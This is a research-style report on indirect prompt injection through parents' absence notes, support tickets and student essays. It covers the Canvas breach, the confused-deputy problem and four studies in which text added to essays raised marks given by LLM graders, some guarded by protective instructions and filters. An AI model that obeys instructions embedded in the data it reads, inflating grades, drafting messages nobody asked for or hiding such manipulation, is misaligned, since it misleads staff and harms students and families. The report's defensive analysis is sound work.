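# Indirect prompt injection through user-written text in institutional record systems

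## How text in a school record reaches an administrator's AI assistant

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts text in a web page, an email or a database record, worded so that a language model reading it later follows it as an instruction. Kai Greshake and colleagues first described the attack in 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. It is called "indirect" because someone other than the attacker prompts the model, usually a person with an honest question and more access than the attacker has.

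Schools, universities and companies keep information about people in record systems, such as a student information system, a customer database or a helpdesk. Most of what these systems hold is dates, codes and numbers, but they also have free-text fields, where a person can type anything, and these give an attacker many places to write. Free text can also carry attacks on ordinary software (the 2026 breach of Canvas, a learning platform, involved hidden code in a support ticket). But until recently, a plain English sentence in one of these fields could do little except inform or mislead the person who read it. Vendors now sell assistants, which are language models connected to a record system that answer a staff member's questions and may take actions for them. Schools want this kind of help. Principals are using AI to reduce absenteeism, as Banerji reported in *Can AI Crack the Code on Some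 of the Biggest Challenges* (2026).

### What the records hold and who writes in them

A student information system, which British schools call a management information system, is the main database a school uses for its daily administration. PowerSchool (2026), a North American supplier whose products support over 60 million students, says its software manages areas including enrolment, attendance, grades, special education and communications.

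Staff write much of the free text in school records. In Nova Scotia, where the provincial school system uses PowerSchool, they record attendance, behaviour, calls to parents and counselling matters in "log entries", each with a subject line and an open text box. Nova Scotia Public Education System's *Creating Log Entries and Log Entry Permissions User Guide* (2024) lists the permissions for each role. Principals, registrars and administrative assistants can all read a teacher's attendance notes. Teachers can see only their own behaviour notes. Some registrars, but not all, can open counsellors' notes. Attendance notes from any year remain searchable. Nova Scotia Public Education System's *PowerSchool & TIENET Updates* (2026) announced another text box, a "debrief description", on the page where staff record incidents.

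Parents also write in the records, mostly about absence. Arbor, a supplier to British schools, has a portal and app where parents enter the start and end of a same-day absence and type the reason. Staff then accept or reject the request. While the request is pending, Arbor shows the note to every guardian who has access to that student. One US district requires a typed explanation, which helps the attendance secretary choose the right code, according to its help page *Report an Absence/Tardy in ParentVUE*. Blackbaud, another supplier, asks parents for a reason and lets them add comments.

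Students can write less in the attendance record itself, but they also fill in profiles and chat with tutoring tools, and that text is stored in the same family of products. University records also include advisers' notes. UW-Superior's *Summary and Note Do's and Dont's* reminds advisers that their notes are part of the student's official record and that students have a right to see them.

Text in a record system tends to pass from people with access to few records to people with access to many. For example, a parent can see one family's records, while the registrar who reads the parent's note may be able to see the whole school's.

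### Assistants now on sale

PowerSchool's PowerBuddy for Data Analysis lets users type questions in plain language. It writes a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, runs it, and returns a table, chart or written summary. PowerSchool's *PowerBuddy for Data Analysis* lists Modesto City Schools, Torrance and the New Orleans public schools among the product's users. According to PowerSchool's *Introducing Connected Intelligence PowerBuddy for Data Analysis*, the product is intended for technology leaders and IT teams. Rama's *PowerSchool Releases AI-Powered Tools for Students, Admins* gives absentee rates and staffing levels as typical subjects of questions.

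PowerSchool describes data access mostly in general terms. It mentions outside penetration tests and a security centre staffed around the clock. It also says districts can control access to PowerBuddy features by user, grade or role, and can set them separately for elementary, middle and high schools. 1EdTech, a standards body for educational technology, lists three reviews of the product in *PowerBuddy for Data Analysis*, but the reviewer it names for AI is a PowerSchool vice-president.

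PowerSchool does not say on its product pages whether a query can reach free-text fields, or whether the text in them goes to the model. The product writes summaries and "insights", so some query results presumably go back to a model. Those results would be mostly text typed by parents if the query returned absence notes, but would contain none if it returned absence counts by grade. PowerSchool also offers staff a summary of the themes, behaviours and learning needs in a student's chats about assignments, so in that feature a model working for staff certainly processes what students wrote.

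Arbor publishes much more about its assistant, Ask Arbor, which runs on models from OpenAI and Google. The model gets data through tool calls, which are requests to run a function, rather than by querying the database itself. Arbor provides separate tools for attendance, behaviour, demographics and student information. Each tool checks what the user has permission to see, fetches the data and passes it to the model, which turns it into an answer. Arbor turns on its AI features for all school users by default, but head teachers can restrict them. It logs every request and the tools the chatbot called.

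Staff can ask Arbor's assistant about attendance, behaviour, timetables, and colleagues' contracts and absences, and Arbor suggests having it draft emails to parents in the same conversation. Arbor says the assistant cannot access meal records or payments. It can book rooms and start the paperwork for an intervention, but it cannot send a message or enter an absence on a pupil's profile until a person has reviewed the draft and clicked to approve it.

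It is also hard to establish whether Ask Arbor reads free text. Arbor says in an older guide that the assistant can give details of behaviour incidents, and one of its sample questions is about absent teachers, "including absence reasons". The details and the reasons could each be codes from a list or sentences that somebody typed. Arbor's *Generating Student Summaries with AI* describes a separate feature that combines attendance, behaviour and attainment data with comments that a member of staff types for the summary. Arbor does not say there whether the data include the written accounts of incidents.

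The makers of Bromcom, another British system, say its AI only interprets the user's question and translates it into a search of the school's database (Moane, *Know your School better with the power of Bromcom AI*). If that is all it does, the results go straight to the screen, and instructions hidden in a note never reach a model. This could change, because Bromcom lists among its future developments a student summary report for parents and a summary of trends in behaviour, and a model could hardly write the student report without receiving pupils' data.

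### From the absence note to the prompt

In an invented case, a parent opens the school's app on Tuesday morning, reports that Maya is ill, and types in the reason box: "Maya has a temperature. Please ask Mr Ellis to send the maths sheet home." The system stores the message with a date and a pupil number. The office is busy and nobody reviews the request, so the absence stays coded as "no reason".

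On Thursday the registrar, who looks after enrolment and attendance records, asks the assistant to summarise the week's unexplained absences and anything families have written about them. The model makes a tool call for absences with that code. The tool checks the registrar's permissions, which cover attendance for the whole school, and returns the matching rows, notes included. The software then assembles the prompt, meaning all the text that the model receives at once. Stripped of formatting, it might run like this:

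> You help school staff. Answer from the records supplied. Summarise this week's unexplained absences and any notes from families. Pupil 2207, Monday, no reason, no note. Pupil 3141, Tuesday, no reason, Maya has a temperature. Please ask Mr Ellis to send the maths sheet home. Pupil 3388, Tuesday, no reason, no note.

The vendor's developer wrote the opening of that paragraph, the registrar wrote the request for a summary, and a parent wrote the lines about Maya. The database stored the parent's lines in their own column, where any ordinary program could have told them apart from a command, but in the prompt they run together with the rest of the text. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) writes that everything is "glued together into a sequence of tokens" (the short pieces of text that a model processes) and that models cannot reliably weigh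 an instruction by where it came from. *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes the passage at more length.

At this point the boundary between instructions and data disappears, because a language model receives both through one channel. In older software, a well-written program sends a database its command and its data through separate channels, and the database never executes the data, whatever words it contains. Developers can put headings around the notes before they reach the model, or add a line telling it to treat them only as information. The cybersecurity specialist Daniel Iwugo calls this prompt hardening and thinks it helps but is not enough. Because the headings and the warning are text in the same channel as the notes, they make the model more likely to treat the notes as material to summarise but cannot guarantee that it will.

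The parent's note is innocent, but it contains an instruction to the school office, "Please ask Mr Ellis". A good summary would report that a family has asked for work to be sent home because their child has a temperature. An assistant with an email function might instead draft a message to Mr Ellis. The registrar might be pleased with the draft, but had asked only for a summary, and the assistant would have written the draft because of the parent's note. An attack would work the same way, with a harmful request. A filter cannot simply reject every note that contains a command, because people often write to a school office to ask it to do things.

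### A product that reads what parents say

Arbor's Auto Absence add-on, in which a model processes parents' words, is the closest product on the market to Maya's case. It turns parents' voicemails into pending absence records. A school can also have it read the subject and body of ordinary emails, though Arbor leaves this setting off by default. Arbor's *Auto Absence FAQs* still describes a product that handles only voicemail. Another supplier's help page, *Suggested Absence Reasons*, describes a similar feature that proposes reasons for absences based on families' messages.

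Auto Absence limits the model's privileges, meaning the data it may read and the actions it may take. The software matches the caller's number to a guardian and will only create records for that guardian's own children. The model works out which of those children the message concerns, proposes the times, and picks an attendance mark from a list that the school can shorten. A member of staff must approve the result. This design is close to privilege separation, which means dividing a system so that the part exposed to untrusted text has few or no privileges. Text is untrusted if its writer should not be able to direct the assistant, even if the writer is an honest parent.

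By default, Arbor copies the full voicemail transcript into the absence note, where it stays, though schools can choose to keep a summary or nothing instead. If an assistant with wider access later reads the full transcript in an absence note, it will be reading the parent's own words. Staff approval offers limited protection, because the person approving wants to know whether the child is really ill and which code to use, and has no particular reason to consider how a language model might interpret the wording months later.

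### The confused deputy

In computer security, this kind of problem is called a confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using privileges that they lack themselves. Norm Hardy coined the term "confused deputy" in 1988 for a compiler, a program that translates source code, which had permission to write to a protected directory containing the company's billing records. A user without access to those records gave the compiler the billing file's name as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

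In the school, the assistant is the deputy. A parent cannot open another family's records, but the registrar can, and so can an assistant answering the registrar's question. Permission checks like Arbor's stop a teacher from using the assistant to see records the teacher could not otherwise see. They do not prevent a confused deputy problem, because the tool checks the rights of the person asking, not who wrote the text in the records. In Nova Scotia's scheme, an assistant reading the same attendance note might or might not have access to counsellors' notes, depending on which registrar asked.

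Hardy's answer was to tie authority to each request, so that the compiler would write to a file only with the rights of whoever had named it. This is difficult to do with an AI assistant because, once the software has assembled the prompt, nothing in it reliably records who wrote each sentence. The prompt therefore contains no distinct request from the parent that could be limited to the parent's rights.

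### Leaks, false answers and unauthorised changes

A confused assistant can do several kinds of harm, of which data theft has drawn the most attention. Willison gives three conditions for it, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. The registrar's assistant meets the first condition because its job requires private data, and the second as soon as it reads a note. Whether it meets the third depends on the product. An assistant that could email parents on its own would offer an obvious route for exfiltration, which means moving data out to someone not entitled to it. Ask Arbor drafts emails but leaves sending them to the user, which helps block that route only if the user reads the draft.

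Willison's conditions concern data theft, so a system that doesn't meet all of them can still be unsafe in other ways. An assistant that can edit records can make unauthorised changes even if it cannot send data out. If it changed the code on a pupil's absence because of an instruction in a note, the school's legal register would be wrong. Arbor guards against this with a review step for absences. But for medical events, the same guide describes the assistant adding the event to the medical page after the user answers a few short questions, with no mention of separate approval.

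A false answer needs even less, because the assistant only has to read the notes and reply. If text in one note led it to leave a pupil out of Thursday's summary, the registrar would see a complete-looking list and nobody would telephone that pupil's home. The assistant sends no email and changes no record, so there is nothing for anyone to approve. Arbor sensibly tells users to check whatever its AI generates, but a registrar who asks for a summary does so to avoid reading all the notes. Arbor also warns that its assistant sometimes produces plausible wrong answers by itself, so a registrar who did notice the missing name would probably assume it was one of those errors.

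Iwugo holds that the risk from indirect prompt injection rises in direct proportion to the privilege and autonomy an organisation gives its AI. This seems about right for leaks and unauthorised changes, but Iwugo underrates the risk of false answers, because an assistant that can only read a single column of notes can still give one.

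## The 2026 Canvas breach: hidden code in a support ticket

In April 2026, attackers stole data from Canvas, a platform that schools and universities use for coursework, grades and messages, after a support worker opened a ticket. They exploited stored cross-site scripting, a long-known flaw in ordinary web software, and the theft involved no AI assistant. But an attacker could take a similar route through a school's absence notes, because in the Canvas breach an outsider left code in a record and it took effect when a staff member with much wider access opened it.

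### How stored cross-site scripting works

A web page reaches the browser as a single text containing both words to display and code to run. Once a person has logged in, the browser attaches proof of the login to each request it sends to the site, so code on the page can request anything that person could. Normally the site's own developers wrote all of that code. If the site puts a user's text or file into a page without first making it harmless, the browser can't distinguish the user's code from the developers' code and runs both.

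The flaw is "stored" when the site saves the user's code and later delivers it to other people. The attacker doesn't need anyone's password, and doesn't need to be online when the code runs.

This flaw is particularly dangerous in a helpdesk. The web security specialist Scott Helme points out that anybody can open a ticket, and that support staff spend all day reading tickets in tools logged in to internal systems, usually with access to more than one customer's data.

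### From the ticket to the ransom note

Instructure, the maker of Canvas, offered individual teachers a free version called Free-for-Teacher. Its *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026) confirmed that someone had exploited a vulnerability "regarding support tickets" in that version. Instructure gave customers the dates of the incident in a webinar on 18 and 19 May, *Technical Deep Dive on Recent Security Incident*. The education technology analyst Phil Hill reported what the speakers disclosed in *A Technical Deep Dive Is Not a Crisis Response*.

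On 22 April the attacker submitted a support ticket that included "a linked file with hidden code". On 25 April a customer service representative opened the ticket, and the code ran in that person's logged-in session. Between 28 and 30 April the attacker used the representative's privileges to collect data through Canvas's APIs, which let other programs request data from it. Instructure detected the activity on 29 April and had revoked the access by 30 April.

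On 6 May Instructure told customers that Canvas was fully operational and that the unauthorised activity had stopped. The next day the attackers used a second cross-site scripting flaw, in the discussion feature, and put a ransom note on the login pages of roughly 300 customers. They posted it using "custom themes", a feature that lets institutions change how their pages look. Instructure took Canvas offline that afternoon, during final exams at many universities.

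Steve Proud, Instructure's chief information security officer, said in the webinar that the second exploit let the attackers "sidestep our earlier fix". Hill suspects that Instructure repaired the one flaw it had found without searching for others like it. That would explain why a similar flaw remained after several days of repairs, even though the security company CrowdStrike was already helping. Instructure said it had no evidence that the attackers took any data on 7 May.

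Accounts differ on where the first piece of code was. After the webinar, Hill interviewed Zach Pendleton, Instructure's chief architect, and wrote in an article based on the interview that the attackers planted the script in uploaded course material, where it stayed until a support agent clicked through to review it. Both accounts can be true if the ticket pointed to a file that the attackers had uploaded to a course. The phrase "linked file" suggests that this is probably what happened, but this is an inference from two short descriptions. Helme also doubts that the code was in the body of the ticket, because Canvas already filtered code out of text typed there.

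If so, the ticket's text only gave a support worker a reason to open the file that contained the code. An attacker targeting an AI assistant would not need the file, because the text itself can redirect the model.

### What the attackers took

Instructure confirmed that the stolen data included usernames, email addresses, course names, enrolment information and messages. It said that course content, students' submitted work and login credentials were safe. OPB's *Deal reached with hackers to delete data* (2026) adds student ID numbers to the list and reports that Instructure saw no sign that the attackers had obtained financial details, government IDs, birth dates or passwords.

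Those assurances cover the fields where Canvas would normally keep such details, but messages are free text. Federal Student Aid, the US government's student aid office, acknowledged in its *Technology Security Alert* (2026) that some messages might incidentally contain personal information. The University of Melbourne's *Canvas LMS cybersecurity incident* (2026) reports that Instructure gave the university data in September confirming that the breach included messages from 2019 to May 2026. The university has since contacted a small number of students whose messages may put them at greater risk of identity theft, and it reminds all students not to send health or other confidential information through Canvas.

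The widely repeated totals of 275 million people and 8,809 institutions came from the attackers. A criminal group called ShinyHunters claimed responsibility, though Instructure had not confirmed the attribution by late June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CMC Releases Analysis and Guidance for Education Sector After Canvas Data Breach* (2026). The law firm Reed Smith traces the 275 million figure to a ransom letter published on 3 May, in which the group claimed to have data on that many individuals at nearly 9,000 schools. The Senate HELP Committee (2026), which oversees education, repeated the figure from press reports in a letter that also put the number of Canvas users at about 30 million. Former students could account for part of the difference, given how far back the messages go. Reed Smith also mentions a press report of 231 million unique email addresses, which would make the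 attackers' claim more plausible, but one person can have several addresses.

The number of affected institutions is also uncertain. The Institute for Security and Technology puts it at 8,809 in *Between a Breach and a Hard Place* (2026), but also reports that US state officials did not know how far to trust the victim list that ShinyHunters posted. The University of Puget Sound (2026) told its staff and students in May that it was among more than 8,000 affected institutions, then reported in June that Instructure had finished its review and found that the university's data was not involved. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, which assesses the financial impact of cyber attacks, put the number of affected UK higher education institutions at about 160.

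### The deal, the officials and the repairs

On 11 May Instructure announced an agreement with the attackers. It said they had returned the data, supplied logs as proof that they had destroyed their copies, and promised not to extort its customers. It admitted there is "never complete certainty" with criminals, and it did not say whether it had paid them. The Cyber Monitoring Centre considers such promises unreliable even when they come with apparent technical proof.

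The student privacy office at the US Department of Education (2026) wrote to Instructure the next day that violations of FERPA, the federal law protecting education records, had likely occurred. It was also concerned that, as it understood, the company had agreed to pay a ransom. It asked for the number of students affected and a long list of security documents, including Instructure's policies on AI use. Two senators on the HELP committee sent their own questions the same day, including questions about the terms of the deal and whether the attackers had taken data that the deal did not cover.

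Many schools stayed disconnected after Instructure said Canvas was safe. Michael Klein of the Institute for Security and Technology held a call with leaders from 22 states on 8 May and another with leaders from 24 states on 11 May, partly to help them decide when to reconnect. Klein, who had advised the Department of Education on cybersecurity, held the calls because he thought the federal government no longer had the capacity to lead.

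Federal Student Aid advised institutions to replace the keys that connect Canvas to other software, look for unusual activity in their logs between 25 April and 8 May, and require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) for every account. Multi-factor authentication is sensible in general but would not have stopped the code in the ticket, which ran after the support worker had logged in. Another identity check before sensitive actions could have helped, and Instructure added more of these checks afterwards.

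Instructure also repaired the two flaws and reorganised the code that cleans user content. It told Free-for-Teacher users that, before briefly reopening the service at the end of May, it had removed the support and administrative functions and separated the service's database and application server from its other systems. CrowdStrike tried elements of the known attacks against the repaired version and found that they no longer worked.

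Instructure had an internal security team, commissioned a penetration test every year, ran automated checks on its code and paid outside researchers who reported flaws, but none of this caught either vulnerability before the attackers did. Hill thinks the attackers must have used AI to find them, since the search would once have taken more skilled labour than the data was worth. This is plausible, but Hill has no direct evidence for it and Pendleton said nothing about it.

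### Making a user's text harmless to a browser

The standard defence against cross-site scripting is to encode what users type before putting it on a page. For example, a less-than sign can mark the start of an instruction in a web page's code, so the site replaces each one in the user's text with a short sequence that means "display a less-than sign here". The browser then shows the support worker exactly what the user typed and runs none of it.

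Canvas can't encode everything, because its discussions allow formatted text, equations and embedded media. The software has to keep the permitted markup and remove the rest, which is harder to get right. Helme recommends displaying files from a separate web address, where a script would have no access to the staff member's login.

Helme also recommends a content security policy, a list of rules that a site sends to the browser about which scripts it may run. Under a strict policy, each approved script carries a random code that changes every time the page loads, and the browser refuses any script without it. Helme argues that this could very plausibly have stopped the attack in the support worker's browser, and that reports of blocked scripts could have alerted Instructure days earlier. Helme's company sells a service that collects such reports, and Helme does not know what policy Instructure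 had or exactly what kind of file the attackers used. The general point is still sound, because the browser applies a fixed rule about what counts as code, and the wording of a user's text cannot change that rule.

### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL injection is a similar attack on databases. A vulnerable program builds a database query by pasting a user's text into a command, so a user who types part of a command into a form can change what the database does. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data. A school's software might send the database the query "find the pupil whose surname is ___" and send the surname separately. If someone types a command into the surname box, the database searches for it as a surname instead of running it.

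In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix that may never come. The NCSC had once suggested that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

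David C argues that databases and browsers process instructions and data differently, so a defence can enforce the difference. A language model processes all the text in its prompt the same way, to predict the next token. In David C's view, labelling untrusted text, training the model and detecting attacks are all attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. David C therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends limiting the damage it can do.

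Maya's absence note shows why encoding does not work for an assistant. "Please ask Mr Ellis to send the maths sheet home" contains no special character that marks it as a request. It is a request because of its meaning, which the assistant needs to write the summary. If the software scrambled the note before the model received it, the model could not summarise it without unscrambling it, which would also restore the request. A browser only has to display the sentence for a person to understand, but an assistant has to understand it, and the same model then determines what the assistant does next.

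### How far the argument goes

Even if a model only predicts tokens, it may still be able to separate instructions from data, because its predictions depend on the whole prompt, including any labels around the note, and training can teach it to treat labelled text differently. David C accepts that such techniques make attacks harder, and says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way programmers have mitigated SQL injection. That cautious claim seems right, because a programmer can explain from the rules of the database why a parameterised query is safe for every possible surname. Nobody can yet explain a trained model's safety that way, so its developers have to estimate its reliability from tests.

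A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence of a successful repair in a language model than in Canvas. When CrowdStrike retried the attacks on Canvas, a failed attack was good evidence that Instructure had closed that particular hole. A model that ignores one malicious note may still follow a reworded version. David C objects to filters that block known phrases for the same reason, since an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways.

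David C's contrast is perhaps too favorable to older software. SQL injection is now rare on websites, but by David C's account this took a decade of breaches, and the remedy works only where programmers have applied it. David C puts cross-site scripting in the same family of flaws with known remedies, yet Canvas had two cross-site scripting flaws in 2026. Instructure also found that some firewall rules meant to block these attacks interfered with legitimate teaching tools that connect to Canvas. A perfect remedy that the vendor failed to apply everywhere is little help to a school whose data has been stolen. The advantage of web software is that once someone finds a flaw, the vendor can repair it and expect the repair to last.

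The argument also applies only to what happens inside the prompt. If ordinary code stops an assistant from sending email, no wording in a note can make it send one. David C wants developers to rely mainly on safeguards like this, which work outside the model. He also wants them to log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to find wording that works. Some risk will remain, and David C advises organisations that cannot tolerate it to consider whether to use a language model for the job at all.

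## Student essays that address an automated grader

The most thorough published tests of prompt injection in education concern automated grading, in which a language model receives a question, a marking scheme and a student's answer, and returns a mark. A student with no technical skill can attempt an indirect prompt injection by adding text to the answer that addresses the model instead of the teacher, in order to get a better mark.

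Grading suits experiments because the output is a number. A researcher can have a model mark the same essay with and without the added text and measure the difference. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 took roughly this approach, with very different results. In one, every attempt to raise a single answer's mark succeeded, while in another, the best models' marks barely changed.

### Large gains on models from 2024 and 2025

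Estonia plans to put its basic-school leaving exams on computers in 2027. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tested whether language models could help mark the essays. The models did fairly well on ordinary ninth-grade essays from a trial exam. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, differed from the average of two human markers by about 3 points out of 27. The researchers then picked 100 of these essays at random, added a final sentence to each that told the model to give the maximum score, and had GPT-4.1 mark them again.

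Every essay's score rose, with gains ranging from 2 to 16 points and averaging 6.43. GPT-4.1 had given the whole ninth-grade set about 18 points out of 27 on average, so a typical essay would have gone up to about 24. The marking method may explain why the sentence didn't bring every essay full marks. The software sent each essay to the model nine times, once for each category in the marking scheme, and the model awarded between 0 and 3 points each time. The sentence had to work all nine times to produce a perfect score.

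Karjus and colleagues describe this as a small investigation, with one model, one sentence and no warning in the prompt about instructions inside essays. They also call most of the gains small, which is hard to reconcile with an average gain of nearly a quarter of the scale.

*When AI Is Fooled* (*Education Sciences*, 2025) tested ordinary chatbots as a busy teacher might use them. The researchers submitted 32 real answers from a business exam at Hong Kong Baptist University, with marking criteria and a sample answer, to the versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity and Copilot available in August 2025. Answers were marked from 0 to 12, with 4 as a pass and 9 or more as a top mark. Some of the texts added to the answers asked for at least a pass, and others asked for a top mark.

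When the researchers submitted answers one at a time, every attempt on every chatbot reached its target. Marks rose by an average of 1.4 to 2.3 points, depending on the chatbot, where the text asked for a pass, and by 3.8 to 5.6 points where it asked for a top mark. But the researchers had first tested wordings on chatbots and adjusted them until they worked reliably. Students can't do that in an exam room, but they can use the same chatbots at home.

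A teacher might also upload the whole class's answers at once. In these batches, requests for a top mark succeeded between 9% and 63% of the time, depending on the chatbot, and the average gains fell to between 0.4 and 2 points. The paper's discussion says that marking in batches amplifies the distortion, but its results suggest the opposite. The marking itself did get worse in batches, as the chatbots' comments matched their marks less well and some comments were repeated. The chatbots were also more generous in batches even without an attack. Four of the six failed nobody, so there were no failing answers on which to test whether they would grant a request for a pass.

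### Smaller gains on newer models

*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, describes roughly 40,000 gradings of 144 papers. University students wrote half of them, and the rest were longer professional research papers. AI models marked each paper out of 10 on five criteria, such as structure and use of evidence. The researchers set the scale so that a typical paper would score near the middle, leaving room for its mark to rise. They added either a single sentence or a long paragraph at the beginning, middle or end of the paper, and had each model mark every version ten times to even out chance variation.

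Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which were among the leading models at the time of the tests, raised their marks by 2.6 percentage points on average. Claude's marks hardly changed, and GPT-5.2's changed too little to matter. Gemini 3 Pro's marks for the longer papers, however, rose by more than 10 percentage points when the long paragraph was at the beginning or in the middle, but did not rise when it was at the end. Marks from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

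*Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) gives a less reassuring picture of newer models. The study used 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. The graders were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers assumed that a student submits once and doesn't know the questions or the marking scheme in advance, so the same added text had to work on every answer.

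Researchers tried short instructions they had written themselves, instructions that another language model wrote and revised, and a long run of made-up grading examples in which worthless answers received full marks. Across all the graders and kinds of text, marks rose in 56.9% of attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the rate below 10% for both kinds of instruction but was vulnerable to the made-up examples.

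The 56.9% figure includes any rise in marks, however small. For instance, even with a protective instruction in place, the model-written text raised 41% of GPT-5 mini's marks, but the average change was only about 5% of the scale. A model can also mark the same answer slightly differently if it grades it twice, so some of the rises were probably due to chance.

### Why the results differ

The studies used different scales, so the table below converts the average changes to percentages of the full scale.

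| Study | Grader | Conditions | Average change in mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karjus and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | One sentence, no protective instruction | +24% |
| *When AI Is Fooled* | Six chatbots | One answer at a time, text asks for a pass | +12% to +19% |
| *When AI Is Fooled* | Six chatbots | One answer at a time, text asks for a top mark | +32% to +47% |
| *When AI Is Fooled* | Six chatbots | Whole class at once, text asks for a top mark | +3% to +17% |
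| Wanjura and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | No protective instruction | +2.6% |
| Wanjura and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | No protective instruction | Nearly +20% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hand-written text, protective instruction | −3% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | Hand-written text, protective instruction | +11% |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Hand-written text, protective instruction | +32% |

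The Wharton report gives the cleanest comparison of old and new models because it tested them all on the same papers with the same added text. GPT-4o mini's grades shifted more than seven times as far as the newer models' grades did on average. But GPT-4o mini is also smaller, so the comparison can't separate the effect of age from that of size.

The other studies suggest that a model's size and generation both matter. GPT-4.1 was a full-sized model, yet one sentence raised every mark it gave, so size alone does not explain the weakness of the older models. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash are newer but cheaper and lighter, and hand-written text raised more than half of their marks even when the prompt included a warning against it. A vendor that replaces a leading model with a cheaper one could therefore weaken a grader without changing anything that teachers can see.

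Newer models probably resist better because their developers trained them to. Li and colleagues suggest that many commercial models have specific protections against well-known attacks. That would explain why demands for full marks did not affect Claude Sonnet 4.6's grading but made-up examples, which contain no demand, did. If this is right, the model has learned to recognise certain kinds of suspicious text but not to separate instructions from data in general. That would fit David C's view that training makes attacks harder without removing the underlying problem.

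The wording of the added text also matters a great deal. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a study of language models that review scientific papers, varied the injected text given to Gemini 3 Flash and found that wording made the most difference, followed by position in the paper. The Hong Kong researchers refined their text until it worked, whereas the Wharton researchers used simple text and warn that more sophisticated attacks could be more effective. The Wharton results are therefore good evidence that leading models resist a crude attempt, but nobody has published a test of those models against the Hong Kong text.

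On the technical blog MPT Solutions, the developer of a quiz grader describes testing two still newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, on twelve worthless answers. Some contained instructions to the grader, and others appealed for sympathy or claimed a professor's approval. Sonnet 5 rejected all twelve without any protective instruction. Haiku 4.5 accepted one, which restated the marking criteria and gave the grader no orders. The test is weak evidence because it used only twelve answers, all written by the developer, but the result agrees with the Wharton report on how well leading models resist manipulation.

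### What a protective instruction changed

Of the four studies, only Li and colleagues' tested protective instructions. They told the grader to treat the student's answer as untrusted and obey nothing in it, to disregard a list of common tricks, or to use only the official marking scheme. They also tested a combination of these instructions.

The instructions made the hand-written text and the made-up examples less effective, but both still raised many marks. With an instruction in place, hand-written text raised 54% of marks from GPT-5 mini, 56% from Gemini 3 Flash and 95% from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 3% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The made-up examples raised 40% of Claude's marks and more than half of every other model's. The instructions changed the marks of honest answers by less than 1%.

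The position of the warning in the prompt may matter. The researchers measured attention in Qwen3-4B, meaning how heavily the model weights different parts of its prompt as it writes. A warning placed before the student's answer cut attention on the injected text by about 55%, while warnings placed after the answer cut it by roughly 30%. They suggest that an early warning works better because it affects how the model processes the text that follows. This is plausible, but they looked at one small model, and attention is only an indirect sign of what determined the mark.

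Filters, which are separate models that screen each answer before the grader reads it, worked better than the instructions. The best one caught 94% of the hand-written attacks and 78% of the made-up examples. Another caught 96% of the hand-written attacks but only 3% of the made-up examples, so a filter's success on familiar text did not reliably predict how it would do on unfamiliar text. The researchers' estimate of how much filtering reduced the attacks' success assumed that every answer the filter caught would get its original mark back. In a real school, someone would have to remove the injected text or mark the answer by hand.

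Results from MPT Solutions suggest that a protective instruction is most useful for cheaper models. The instruction corrected Haiku 4.5's one mistake and made no difference to Sonnet 5, which had made none.

### What a teacher would notice

None of the four studies measured what happens when a person checks the marks. Karjus and colleagues think that a person would probably catch an injection, and *When AI Is Fooled* recommends that teachers stay involved and cross-check the model's output. European Union law classes AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. A person will therefore usually be involved, but whether they notice an injection depends on what they look at.

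A teacher reading the essay would see a sentence addressed to the automated grader unless the student hid it. *When AI Is Fooled* assumes that the student does hide it, so that software extracts the sentence from the file but a person looking at the page sees only an ordinary answer.

Evidence is mixed on whether the model's comments would alert a teacher to an attack. Li and colleagues found that after a successful attack the grader's explanation often mentioned an updated instruction, which should make a teacher suspicious. In the Hong Kong experiment, Copilot's comments on individual answers usually matched the inflated marks, so a teacher would have had little reason to doubt the marks. DeepSeek and Grok sometimes gave the mark the student had asked for but wrote comments that clearly did not justify it.

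A teacher would rarely hear about failed attempts either. In the Wharton experiment, only 1.4% of the leading models' gradings mentioned an injection. For Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted best, the figure was 0.1%. Gradings mentioned the single sentence more often than the long paragraph, perhaps because the paragraph also included an instruction not to mention it. If so, a model could refuse the request for marks and still follow that instruction. Students could therefore try this every week without their school ever finding out. Wanjura and colleagues advise using another language model to review the graders' output where the stakes are high.

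Another possible check is to compare the machine's mark with a person's. In Estonia's upper-secondary exam, two people mark each essay and the student receives the average, with a third review if the marks differ by more than 30%. In one arrangement that Karjus and colleagues propose, a machine would replace one marker and a human moderator would settle large disagreements. But in their injection test, on ninth-grade essays, the average gain was 24% of the scale. If the 30% refers to the full scale, a gain of that size would not trigger another review by itself, and half of it would remain in the final mark. This check would catch the essay that gained 16 points but miss many of the others. A person who looked for odd text in the essay file would probably do better.

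### From the grader to the registrar's assistant

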